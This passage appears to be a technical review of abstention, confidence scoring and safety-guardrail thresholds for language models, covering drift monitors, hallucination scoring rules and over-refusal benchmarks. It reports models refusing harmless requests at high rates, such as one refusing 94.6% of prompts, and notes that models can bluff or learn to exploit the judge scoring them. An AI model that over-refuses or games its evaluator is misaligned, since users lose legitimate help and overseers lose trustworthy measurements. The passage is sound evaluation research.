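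Different kinds of shift need different monitors. Saeed and colleagues found that monitoring confidence and inputs missed changes in how often each option was correct. A test that checked windows of 50 cases for unusual frequencies of predicted options caught 95–99% of these changes. None of these monitors can detect concept drift that leaves inputs, scores and predictions unchanged.

Leong tried to correct the threshold after an alarm without waiting for labels, using a standard method that gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new data. A second model estimates the weights by learning to distinguish old inputs from new ones, based on the long lists of numbers that the safety classifiers use to represent text. For three of the four classifiers, this model separated old from new perfectly. It found no old examples that resembled the new data and gave them all the same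 minimum weight. This is equivalent to no reweighting, and the system raised no error.

Compressing the representations to 32 numbers partly fixed the problem. On jailbreak prompts, the share of conformal sets that contained the true class rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, close to the 90% target. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again for both. Leong did not measure how often the classifiers abstained after the fix, so part of the improvement may have come from abstaining more. The fix was also not tested on other shifts. In this test, the old examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, a change that this kind of reweighting isn't designed to correct.

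### The cost of adapting

The main drawback of continuous adaptation, compared with a fixed threshold and an alarm, is that it needs more labels. For a service with 10,000 requests a day, adaptive conformal inference in its basic form requires the true class of every request. If reviewers label a random 1% instead, the service gets at most 100 labelled accepted cases a day, and the selective-risk rule above takes at least ten days to bring its guarantee down to 7.1% for a 5% cap.

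An alarm followed by a direct test is much faster after a sudden change. The KS monitor needed about 40 prompts to detect Leong's large shifts. After that, as few as 59 labelled accepted cases can be enough to certify a 5% cap, and reviewers could label that many in a day.

The main drawback of alarms is having to respond to false ones. Leong's monitors raised false alarms in 2–9.5% of harmless streams of 500 prompts. A service with 10,000 requests a day receives the equivalent of 20 such streams, so it should expect between one false alarm every two or three days and two a day. If each false alarm triggers a stricter threshold for a day, lowering coverage from 80% to 50%, people have to handle 3,000 more cases. A good procedure would therefore check a sample of labels before keeping the stricter threshold for long.

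*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works roughly this way. When its monitors detect a possible shift in the data, it requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and computes an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is below a set limit, the model keeps running with low-cost corrections. Otherwise, the system abstains or hands cases over, and may return to an older model or retrain. In tests on medical images, pictures in several styles and artificial data, with delayed labels and a cost for each action, it had almost no safety violations at moderate cost. It did better than constant adaptation, scheduled retraining and an alarm alone. The comparison with the alarm is less informative than it seems, because an alarm that triggers no action cannot prevent errors.

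A moving threshold is also harder to audit. The same request may pass one day and fail the next, and each change in the threshold makes earlier test results less relevant. Users may also change their requests in response to the filter, which can shift the threshold again and lead users to make further changes.

Continuous updating is worth these drawbacks when correct answers arrive quickly and for nearly every case, as they do for market volatility. Most safety filters lack such feedback, so a fixed threshold with an alarm is the better default for them, provided reviewers also label a small random sample of requests every week, including blocked ones. That sample is the only protection against slow drift that never sets off the alarm.

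## How well can a language model's confidence decide when it should answer?

A language model's confidence can identify many of its mistakes on factual questions and mathematics problems, especially when the confidence comes from a separate score trained on labelled answers. It is much less reliable on some other tasks. In one test on biomedical questions, withholding the least confident fifth of the answers led to a higher error rate than giving them all.

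### Judging answers and scoring confidence

A language model can write the same correct answer in many ways, so comparing two labels is not enough to check it. Researchers usually have another language model judge the answers, and its mistakes affect the measured selective risk. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that such a judge may mark a bluff as correct. A model can also learn to exploit the judge that scores it during training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore used one judge for training and another for testing in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (2026).

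Confidence is also harder to define for a language model, because the model computes how probable a text is rather than how likely it is to be true. It generates text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and computes a probability for each. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities gives a confidence score without running the model again. The score can be low for a true answer because the model could have worded it in several ways.

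Measuring agreement between samples avoids this problem. A program asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and checks whether the answers match. Semantic entropy, a common version, groups the answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. It takes a lot of computation because the model must generate several answers to each question.

The model can also rate its own answer. It may state its confidence in words or as a percentage, or a program can prompt it to judge whether the answer is true and read the probability it assigns to "true", a score known as P(True).

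A probe is a small classifier that uses the language model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is right. It adds little computation, but its designer needs labelled answers to train it and should retrain it whenever the language model changes.

### When a guess is worth making

Kalai and colleagues proposed adding a scoring rule to each test question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence level that the question states. If the model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it has an expected score of

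*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying this by 1 − *t* gives *p* − *t*, so answering is better than saying "I don't know" exactly when *p* is above *t*. This is Chow's rule with *d* = 1 − *t*.

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.)

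Plain accuracy is the case where *t* = 0. Wrong answers lose no points, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, which succeeds one time in 365. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that guesses scores about 10 points on average, while one that always answers "I don't know" scores zero. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, guessing would lose an average of almost 3 points per question. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

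A later version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how much the scoring can matter. Two OpenAI models answered 4,326 short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. The last three rows below apply different penalties to the results, per 100 questions:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
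| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score with no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

o4-mini has the higher plain accuracy, but GPT-5-mini scores better if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.08. When both models were told always to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead came from guessing more often. Neither model chose well which questions to answer. GPT-5-mini was right on only 43% of the questions it chose to answer, so with a penalty of 1 it would have scored better by declining them all.

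Stating the scoring rule in the question helps only partly. Kalai and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, this time telling them how much credit they would get for abstaining. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than if they had abstained on every question. At the 75% threshold, for example, they should have answered only when more than 75% confident, but fewer than 75% of their answers were right. The same was true at 90%.

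A simple agreement check improved these scores. The same model wrote two answers, judged whether they were consistent, and declined to answer if they were not. Without a stated scoring rule, this reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. The check looks harmful if judged by accuracy alone, but it removed about four wrong answers for each correct answer lost.

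### Trained abstention and thresholds

Developers can also train a model to abstain. TruthRL does this with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and an adjustable *r* for abstaining. An answer with probability *p* of being correct has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1, so the model should answer when *p* is above (1 + *r*)/2. Setting *r* to −0.5, 0 or 0.5 should therefore produce a threshold of 25%, 50% or 75%, and coverage should fall as *r* rises.

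Zhang and colleagues found that changing the reward for abstaining barely affected coverage. They trained three models with each of the three rewards and tested them on three sets of factual questions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, coverage differed by at most 5 percentage points across the rewards. In the ninth, coverage rose from 38% to 46% as the reward for abstaining increased, although a larger reward should make a model answer less often.

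A model trained to abstain does so in the text it generates, so the operator has no cut-off to adjust and each trained model has a single operating point. With a separate confidence score, the operator can vary the threshold to get a curve of operating points. An operator could add such a threshold to a model trained to abstain, but this could only lower its coverage further.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches at equal coverage, where a method can have fewer errors because it answers better or because it chooses better which answers to withhold. They separated these effects by comparing each method with the model before training:

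remaining errors = original errors − net corrections − wrong answers withheld.

The original model would have given wrong answers to 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined, compared with 84.6% of those declined by a threshold on semantic entropy and 59.5% of those declined by a threshold on token probability. TruthRL was no better than semantic entropy at choosing which questions to decline. Its advantage came from better answers, with net corrections equal to about 5% of the questions it answered.

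This suggested training a model only to answer correctly and using a threshold to decide when it should abstain. The table shows selective risk averaged over the nine combinations, with each row measured at the trained method's coverage. Both thresholds use a probe.

| Method trained to abstain | Its own risk | Threshold on the original model | Threshold on a model trained for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
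| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, *r* = 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Applying a confidence threshold to the original model worked better than R-Tuning, which trains on examples labelled "I don't know", and UCPO, which adjusts the reward for abstaining during training.

The comparison with TruthRL is much closer. Across its three rewards, the accuracy-trained model with a threshold was better by 1.5 percentage points on average and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where it was about 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was better by 0.3 points on average. The stronger argument for a threshold is that it can be adjusted after training.

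Accuracy training can also damage the confidence signals. On Llama-3.1-8B, token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often became noticeably worse at telling wrong answers from right ones, while a probe retrained on the new model still did this well. Better answers usually made up for the loss, so accuracy training lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

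### Stopping in the middle of a solution

A model that reasons step by step can spend a long time on a solution that fails. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use a probe after every token to estimate the chance that the final answer will be right. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0 and stopping is worth *r*, the model stops when the estimate falls below *r*. They trained the probe on many of the model's finished solutions, each marked right or wrong, to predict that mark from every point in the text.

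Continuing a solution differs from answering because the model can still stop later. Suppose success is worth 1, stopping is worth 0.4, and the chance of success is 0.35, but the next step will reveal whether the approach works. Taking that step, and stopping if the approach fails, is worth 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.61. The rule from Davidov and colleagues would stop too early here, because 0.35 is less than 0.4. They prove that, with exact probabilities, their rule never does worse on average than either always finishing the solution or deciding before it begins whether to attempt it. A single later check can still do better than the rule if weak solutions tend to recover.

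They tested the rule on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (OlympiadBench). On GSM8K, two small models solved 87% and 88% of the problems. Accuracy among completed answers rose to about 92% when the models stopped on 10% of problems, and to 99% when they stopped on 90%. The gains over other methods were larger on the competition problems. The table shows accuracy among completed answers when each method abstained on 90% of them:

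| Model | Accuracy without abstaining | Best method deciding at the start | Best method deciding at one fixed point | Checking at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

Even a good ranking loses many correct answers at such low coverage. Out of 1,000 competition problems, Phi-3 would solve about 160 if it always finished. With the rule, it finishes 100 and gets 64 of them right, so it abandons about 96 that it would have solved. A higher threshold stops more solutions and makes the remaining answers more accurate, although the paper's text mistakenly states the opposite.

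Deciding at the start whether to answer saves the most computation. Checking throughout the solution saved 63–86% as many tokens as deciding at the start when the model declined 10% of problems, and 92–95% as many when it declined 90%. The main comparison does not include a probe applied to the finished solution. Such a probe would save no tokens, but it would show how much stopping early reduces accuracy.

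The probe seems to generalize beyond the test it was trained on. When Davidov and colleagues trained it on the grade-school problems, it worked almost as well on the competition problems as a probe trained on those. They also trained a probe to predict whether a text would turn out toxic. With this probe, the model had to stop on 30% of prompts for every completed text to be non-toxic, while the best alternative had to decline 60%.

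### Scientific claims and questions

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tested abstention on claims and questions that come with written evidence. A language model splits each into conditions that must hold. A separate model scores how strongly each sentence of the evidence supports or contradicts each condition, and fixed rules turn the scores into an answer. Confidence is the largest gap between support and contradiction on any essential condition.

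They repeated the test with six language models doing the splitting. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe", all six had a higher error rate at 80% coverage than when they answered everything:

| Language model | Error rate at full coverage | At 90% coverage | At 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
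| DeepSeek | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.0% | 63.3% | 61.9% |
| Mistral Large | 62.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% |

With GPT-4o-mini, about a third of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 56% of the answers the system gave. The six results are not independent, because they share the same questions and evidence scorer, but they still contradict the paper's conclusion that abstention substantially reduces errors at moderate coverage. One likely cause is that a single clearly settled condition can make the confidence score high, even if the evidence for another condition is missing.

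On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the error rate fell from about 60% at full coverage to about 50% at 80% coverage. But the test had a serious flaw, because "not enough information" must have been the right answer to every claim. When Abdaljalil and colleagues switched off the evidence scorer, the system gave that answer every time and scored 100%. The result shows that abstaining removed some unfounded verdicts, but it cannot show whether the confidence score separates correct verdicts of "supported" or "refuted" from incorrect ones.

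The curves also seem to start from zero risk at zero coverage, which makes abstaining look better than it is. Without the evidence scorer, every PubMedQA answer had the same minimal confidence and 82.5% were wrong, so no threshold could have improved the error rate. Yet the paper reports a risk of 66.0% at 80% coverage, which is exactly 0.8 × 82.5%.

### Tasks on which token probability ranks errors poorly

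Token probability is a good score on some tasks and a poor one on others, even for the same model. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) compared token probability with a probe on nine models and five kinds of multiple-choice question. The probe combines token probability with measures of how each layer changes the network's internal representation, such as whether later layers reinforce or reverse earlier changes. The table gives AURC, the average selective risk over all coverages, for two of the larger models. Each cell shows token probability first and the probe second.

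| Task | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-67B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 1.9% / 1.1% | 1.5% / 1.5% |
| Commonsense inference | 4.6% / 1.8% | 3.0% / 2.8% |
| General knowledge | 7.3% / 5.3% | 11.6% / 11.8% |
| Choosing a reply in a dialogue | 17.0% / 9.5% | 14.7% / 9.4% |
| Choosing a summary of a document | 25.6% / 8.8% | 31.4% / 11.3% |

On reading comprehension, the probe and token probability were within a percentage point of each other for all nine models, and token probability was slightly better for three. On summaries, the probe lowered AURC by 10 to 21 points compared with token probability for every model. Both scores ranked the same answers, so the difference comes entirely from the ranking. Many wrong summaries evidently had high token probabilities, although the network's activations contained signs of the error.

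The probe had an advantage because it used about 8,000 labelled questions from each task, while token probability used none. Eusebi and colleagues also tested only choices among four options, so the results may not apply to summaries that a model writes itself. But where labels are available, a probe can help more than a larger model. On the summary task, Qwen2.5-7B with the probe had a lower AURC (20.7%) than a model ten times its size using token probability (25.6%).

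## How much usefulness do guardrail thresholds cost for the safety they add?

A good guardrail can stop most harmful requests with almost no loss of usefulness, but stopping the last few means refusing more harmless ones. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, a blocking threshold of 0.90 cut the harmful prompts that a language model answered from 527 to 47 out of 720, and only one more harmless prompt out of 250 went unanswered. Lowering the threshold from 0.765 to 0.50 stopped the model from answering 16 more harmful prompts but caused 17 more refusals of harmless ones.

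### What the two axes measure

The miss rate and the false-block rate describe a filter on its own. Tests of a complete system usually measure the share of harmful prompts that get an answer and the share of harmless prompts that don't. These figures differ from the filter's own rates because the language model also refuses some requests. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, with no filter, the small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refused 193 of the 720 harmful prompts.

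Measuring only safety or only usefulness can mislead. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested language models on prompts about biological research and compared the models using Youden's *J*, the share of dangerous requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. Kimi K2.6 looked very safe because it refused 94.6% of all prompts, but it refused harmless requests almost as often as dangerous ones, so its *J* was only 0.038. Grok 4.20 refused 46.3% and had the highest *J*, 0.787. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.234, down from 0.667 for version 4.6, entirely because it refused more harmless prompts. The requests counted as dangerous were dual-use, meaning they can serve research as well as harm, so some biologists would dispute that refusing them is always correct.

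### One filter at several thresholds

Cognetti and Krishnamachari used 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set and 450 prompts from XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts that sound alarming and 200 unsafe ones. They compared the language model alone, the model behind a single threshold of 0.50 on Jev's risk score, and the three-band gate described earlier, which reviews the response when a prompt scores between 0.30 and 0.90. They saved one response to every prompt, along with the scores, so they could calculate the result of any other threshold without running the models again.

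| Set-up | Harmful prompts answered, of 720 | Harmless prompts refused, of 250 | Responses reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 (73.2%) | 3 (1.2%) | 0 |
| Single threshold, 0.90 | 47 (6.5%) | 4 (1.6%) | 0 |
| Single threshold, 0.765 | 33 (4.6%) | 10 (4.0%) | 0 |
| Single threshold, 0.50 | 17 (2.4%) | 27 (10.8%) | 0 |
| Three bands, original cut-offs | 40 (5.6%) | 10 (4.0%) | 79 |
| Three bands, tuned cut-offs | 27 (3.8%) | 10 (4.0%) | 28 |

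The original three-band gate refused 17 fewer harmless prompts than the single threshold of 0.50 but answered 23 more harmful ones. The better choice depends on how bad each mistake is and on how common harmful prompts are. Harmful prompts were far more common in this test than in most real traffic.

However, a single threshold of 0.765 is better than the original gate. It refused the same number of harmless prompts, answered seven fewer harmful ones and needed no reviews. The original gate therefore looked attractive only because it was compared with a much stricter single threshold.

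The effect of the threshold also depended on the test set. Jev's average score was 0.98 on AdvBench, 0.87 on the unsafe XSTest prompts and 0.14 on the safe ones. Switching from the single threshold of 0.50 to the original gate increased the number of prompts answered from 2 to 3 on AdvBench, but from 15 to 37 on the unsafe XSTest prompts. A designer who tested only on AdvBench would therefore see little effect from the threshold.

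### Does reviewing the response help?

Cognetti and Krishnamachari measured the effect of the review by working out what the gate would have done without it. Every prompt scoring below 0.90 would have gone straight to the language model, as with a single threshold of 0.90. Adding the review blocked 13 responses, seven to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones. One of the harmless prompts asked how to stage a massacre for a TV show. The prompt scored 0.41, so a single threshold of 0.50 would have let it through, but the response scored 0.64 and the gate withheld it.

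The review thus prevented seven harmful answers but added six refusals. Lowering the single threshold from 0.90 to 0.765 also added six refusals, but it prevented 14 harmful answers. With the original cut-offs, reviewing responses was half as effective as being stricter about prompts.

Tuning all three cut-offs together made the gate more useful. The best combination passed prompts that scored below 0.60, blocked those that scored 0.78 or more, and withheld reviewed responses that scored 0.43 or more. It answered six fewer harmful prompts than the single threshold of 0.765 did, with the same number of refusals. When both designs were allowed to refuse up to 10% of harmless prompts, the difference shrank to two harmful prompts out of 720.

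Even these small gains come from tests on the same prompts used to choose the cut-offs. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also chose cut-offs on 60% of the data, with refusals of harmless prompts capped at 10%, and tested them on the rest. The best three-band gate had no middle band, so it worked as a single threshold. Both designs answered 2.8% of the harmful prompts and refused 14% of the harmless ones, above the cap. The test portion had only 100 harmless prompts, and a system with a true refusal rate of 10% would refuse 14 or more of them about 12% of the time, so the overshoot may be chance. One split is too little evidence to tell whether reviewing responses is worthwhile, but on this evidence a well-chosen single threshold is the better default.

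The labels limit what these figures mean. The study counted a prompt as answered if a non-empty response reached the user and contained none of 14 common refusal phrases, whether or not the response was harmful. One author read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and judged 34 harmful. If that share is typical, the unfiltered model gave harmful help on about 62% of the harmful prompts, compared with the 73.2% counted as answered. Refusals were also mislabeled, since one of the three unfiltered "refusals" was an ordinary answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

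The model was also very small, and its replies stopped at 120 tokens. A stronger model might refuse more harmful prompts on its own, but its answers to the rest could be more dangerous.

### Why 0.5 is a poor default

Many designers block anything with a risk score above 0.5. This is the best threshold if the scores are true probabilities and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but neither condition usually holds.

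*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested guardrails on prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For two specialised guardrails, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 was highest at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell at higher thresholds. If their scores had been true probabilities, the threshold that maximised F1 would have been half the best F1. A peak near 0.1 therefore suggests that both guardrails gave many harmful cases scores that were far too low.

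The same threshold can also block a larger share of harmful prompts in one language than in another. A smaller version of ShieldGemma had an F1 of 44.8% on English prompts and 8.2% on the same prompts in Burmese. Judging by these scores and its false-block rates, it caught about 104 of 349 harmful prompts in English and about 15 in Burmese.

Moving the threshold made little difference for Gemma 3 27B, a general language model that Tasawong and colleagues used as a guardrail without special training. It flagged too much at almost every setting. In English, its F1 was close to Llama Guard's (84.6% against 84.1%), but it blocked 44% of the harmless prompts, compared with 12% for Llama Guard. Gemma caught about 62 more harmful prompts and wrongly blocked about 81 more harmless ones. Most operators would prefer one of these results to the other, despite the similar F1 scores.

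Reviewing only a middle band of scores would have missed many of the cases that people find hardest to judge. The benchmark labels content "sensitive" if it might upset some people without being clearly harmful, such as criticism of a royal family. Tasawong and colleagues expected this content to get middling scores, but all three models often scored it as clearly safe or clearly harmful.

### Blocking, warning and rewriting

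How much usefulness is lost also depends on what happens when a score crosses the threshold. Tasawong and colleagues compared three responses to prompts flagged by Llama Guard: blocking the prompt, adding a warning to the language model's instructions, and adding the warning while also rewriting harmful output. Each cell shows the share of safe replies, then the share of replies that were not refusals.

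| Action | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% / 79.2% | 85.4% / 81.5% |
| Block | 96.8% / 61.8% | 95.0% / 61.6% |
| Warn | 94.7% / 69.3% | 91.4% / 69.0% |
| Warn and rewrite | 95.2% / 69.3% | 93.4% / 68.4% |

Blocking and warning reduced responsiveness by about the same amount for each percentage point of safety gained. With Gemma, responsiveness fell by 3.3 points under blocking and 3.1 under warnings. With Llama, it fell by 2.1 under both. Rewriting reduced responsiveness less, by 2.7 points with Gemma and 1.6 with Llama.

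Responsiveness here counts replies to harmful prompts as well as harmless ones, unlike the measure in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's study, which counts refusals of harmless prompts. Blocking exactly the prompts that people had labelled harmful lowered Gemma's responsiveness to 54.6%, even though it blocked no harmless prompts. This drop is a real loss only to the extent that safe replies to harmful requests are useful. The safety figures may overstate the benefit of Llama Guard's filtering, because Llama Guard itself judged some of the responses.

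### Rules for choosing the threshold

Common rules for choosing a threshold can give very different values for the same filter. As a prompt classifier alone, Jev had its best F1 (0.971) at a threshold of 0.60. Cognetti and Krishnamachari scored the whole system, including the language model's own refusals, by averaging the F1 for harmful prompts and the F1 for harmless ones, and the best single threshold on that score was 0.74. Among the three single thresholds in the earlier table, Youden's *J* is highest at 0.90.

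Maximising Youden's *J* is the same as minimising the miss rate plus the false-block rate. The two rates count equally, so if only 1% of prompts are harmful, the rule treats one miss as 99 times as bad as one false block.

A more cautious rule lowers the threshold until the filter misses nothing in the sample. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, compared it with Youden's rule on three toxicity classifiers, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples:

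| Classifier built on | Youden threshold | Missed / wrongly blocked | Zero-miss threshold | Missed / wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 14 / 6 | 0.13 | 0 / 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 15 / 25 | 0.15 | 0 / 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0 / 3 | 0.80 | 0 / 3 |

The two rules give the same result for the best classifier, which can catch every harmful example while blocking few harmless ones. The weaker classifiers have to block most of the harmless examples to eliminate their last 14 or 15 misses.

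A threshold that misses no harmful examples in a sample may still miss some later. If a designer sets the threshold at the lowest score among 100 harmful examples, the filter should miss about 1% of similar new ones on average, and it has about a 5% chance of missing more than 3%. Kezins and colleagues also scored 10,000 known harmful examples, and the lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all far below the zero-miss thresholds.

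The rule gets stricter as the sample grows, because a larger sample usually has a lower minimum. With all 10,000 examples, GPT-2's threshold would fall to 0.002 and the filter would block nearly everything. One mislabelled example could have the same effect. A designer who wants very few misses should set an explicit limit on them, such as 1%, and test whether the filter meets it.

Many designers instead cap the false-block rate and catch as many harmful inputs as they can within that limit. *Gate AI* (2026) describes a security filter that uses the threshold with the best F1 among those that wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless inputs. It says that users start to ignore or bypass a detector above roughly that rate. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), on a detector of AI-written text, notes that Youden's rule gives a single operating point, while a cap lets the operator choose the false-alarm rate.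 A cap makes explicit how often harmless inputs may be blocked, but the designer still needs a margin for sampling error.

The right threshold also depends on what the filter does with a flagged case. A needless warning is less of a nuisance than a missing answer, so more false alarms are acceptable when the filter only displays a warning. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) predicted which queries to a clinical language model would lead users to reject the response. It chose thresholds with F-beta, a version of F1 that weights a miss *β*² times as heavily as a false alarm. For withholding responses, *β* was 0.12, and the filter flagged about 25 queries in the test set, only three of them wrongly. For displaying a warning, *β* was 2 or 4, and the filter caught 94–99% of the responses that users would reject.

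Designers should choose the threshold on data that the final test does not use, whatever rule they follow. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a guardrail that decides whether an AI agent should act, ask its user or refuse. The paper first chose the threshold between acting and asking by trying a range of values on the test set, then chose it again on separate validation data. The new threshold was slightly lower, so the agent acted without asking a little more often, but the conclusions held.

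If the operator can weight each kind of mistake by how bad it is, none of these rules is needed, because the right threshold is the one with the lowest weighted total of mistakes on labelled data. Otherwise, a cap on one rate is usually better than F1 or Youden's *J*, which weight the mistakes in ways that are easy to overlook.

### One score for strict and loose policies

A children's app and a forum for crime writers may need very different thresholds on the same guardrail. Changing the threshold can serve both only if the score measures how serious the content is. Most guardrails are trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels, so their score measures confidence that the content breaks one particular policy. A mild insult that clearly breaks the policy can score as high as instructions for murder, and no threshold can then allow the insult and block the instructions.

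Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, built a benchmark, FlexBench, to test this. It contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses in five tiers of severity: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. A strict policy allows only the benign tier, a moderate policy also allows the low tier, and a loose one blocks only the high and extreme tiers. Ding and colleagues chose a new threshold for each policy on separate validation data, for existing guardrails and for their own model, FlexGuard. The table shows F1 on prompts:

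| Guardrail | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0% | 83.1% | 78.3% |
| FlexGuard, thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 | 80.6% | 83.6% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, tuned thresholds | 83.0% | 75.2% | 67.1% |
| BingoGuard 8B, tuned thresholds | 81.8% | 72.5% | 68.3% |
| Doubao 1.8, told the policy in words | 78.1% | 79.9% | 73.8% |
| Blocking everything | 66.7% | 54.5% | 40.0% |

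Qwen3Guard's F1 fell by 16 percentage points from the strict policy to the loose one, even with a new threshold for each. Ding and colleagues conclude that re-tuning thresholds does not make yes-or-no guardrails reliable across policies.

Part of that fall would happen to any guardrail, because F1 tends to drop when harmful cases are rarer, and the strict policy counts half of the examples as harmful while the loose one counts a quarter. A filter that caught 85% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 15% of harmless ones under both policies would see its F1 drop from 85% to 74%. Comparing guardrails under the same policy is fairer. FlexGuard leads Qwen3Guard by only 1 point under the strict policy but by 11 under the loose one, where the score has to separate moderate harm from serious harm.

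The tuning also seems to have gone wrong for some of the other guardrails. WildGuard's tuned F1 on responses was 66.7% under the strict policy and 54.5% under the moderate one, exactly the scores it would get by blocking everything. Without tuning, its F1 under the moderate policy was 77.5%. BingoGuard's F1 on prompts under the moderate policy was also higher before tuning, at 79.1%. If we use the better of each existing guardrail's tuned and untuned results, FlexGuard's lead on responses is 2 points or less under every policy. Its clear advantage is on prompts under the loose policy.

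### Training a score to follow severity

Public training data rarely include severity ratings, so Ding and colleagues had a large language model, Doubao 1.6 Pro, score each example from 0 to 100 using a detailed rubric. To make the scores agree with the original labels, they then rescaled them to between 0 and 40 for examples labelled safe and between 40 and 100 for those labelled unsafe. A raw score of 70, for instance, became 28 for a safe example and 82 for an unsafe one.

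FlexGuard first learned to imitate these scores and the reasoning behind them. It then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for naming the right kind of harm and −1 for the wrong one, plus

2 − 4 × |predicted score − target score| ÷ (largest possible error).

If the target is 80, the largest possible error is 80, so a prediction of 60, which is off by 20, earns 2 − 4 × 20/80 = 1 point. Smaller errors therefore earn more points, whereas a yes-or-no reward would give every wrong prediction the same score.

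Removing this part of the reward lowered average F1 on prompts from 81.8% to 69.7%. Training the same kind of model on yes-or-no labels gave 64.3%. Turning those labels into random scores, mostly low for safe examples and mostly high for unsafe ones, gave 64.6%, so a continuous score doesn't help unless it reflects severity.

The target scores agree with people only roughly. On 1,000 examples, Doubao and people chose the same label for 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses, which rose to 72.1% and 65.1% after the adjustment. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with people on only 51–56% before the adjustment. Doubao matched people better on the order of severity than on exact labels, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for responses (1 would be a perfect match). The rank correlations are more relevant here because thresholds depend mainly on the order of the scores.

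FlexGuard had an advantage on FlexBench because it was trained with the same kind of rubric that defined the benchmark's tiers. A language model also proposed the benchmark's labels, which people then corrected. On public benchmarks with yes-or-no labels, FlexGuard's average F1 on prompts was 84.0%, about the same as BingoGuard's 84.4%. An operator with a single fixed policy would gain little from FlexGuard, but an operator who serves several policies, or expects to loosen a strict one, has more reason to use a severity score.

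### Rejecting the guardrail's own decisions

A guardrail can also abstain when its decision is doubtful. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) adds this ability to guardrails that return only "block" or "allow". A second model uses the input and the guardrail's decision to estimate the probability that the decision is right. If the estimate is below a threshold, the system rejects the decision and can send the case to a stronger automated check. The method is meant for services whose privacy rules forbid people from reading user inputs, so it learns only from public labelled data.

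They tested it with three guardrails on 13 datasets, always training the second model on twelve and testing on the remaining one. The guardrails missed 46–59% of harmful inputs on average. Ranking their decisions by the second model's estimates lowered AURC, the average selective risk over all coverages, from 0.33–0.44 to 0.17–0.22. The best second model for each guardrail could keep 24–36% of decisions with an error rate of at most 10%, or 38–52% with an error rate of at most 15%.

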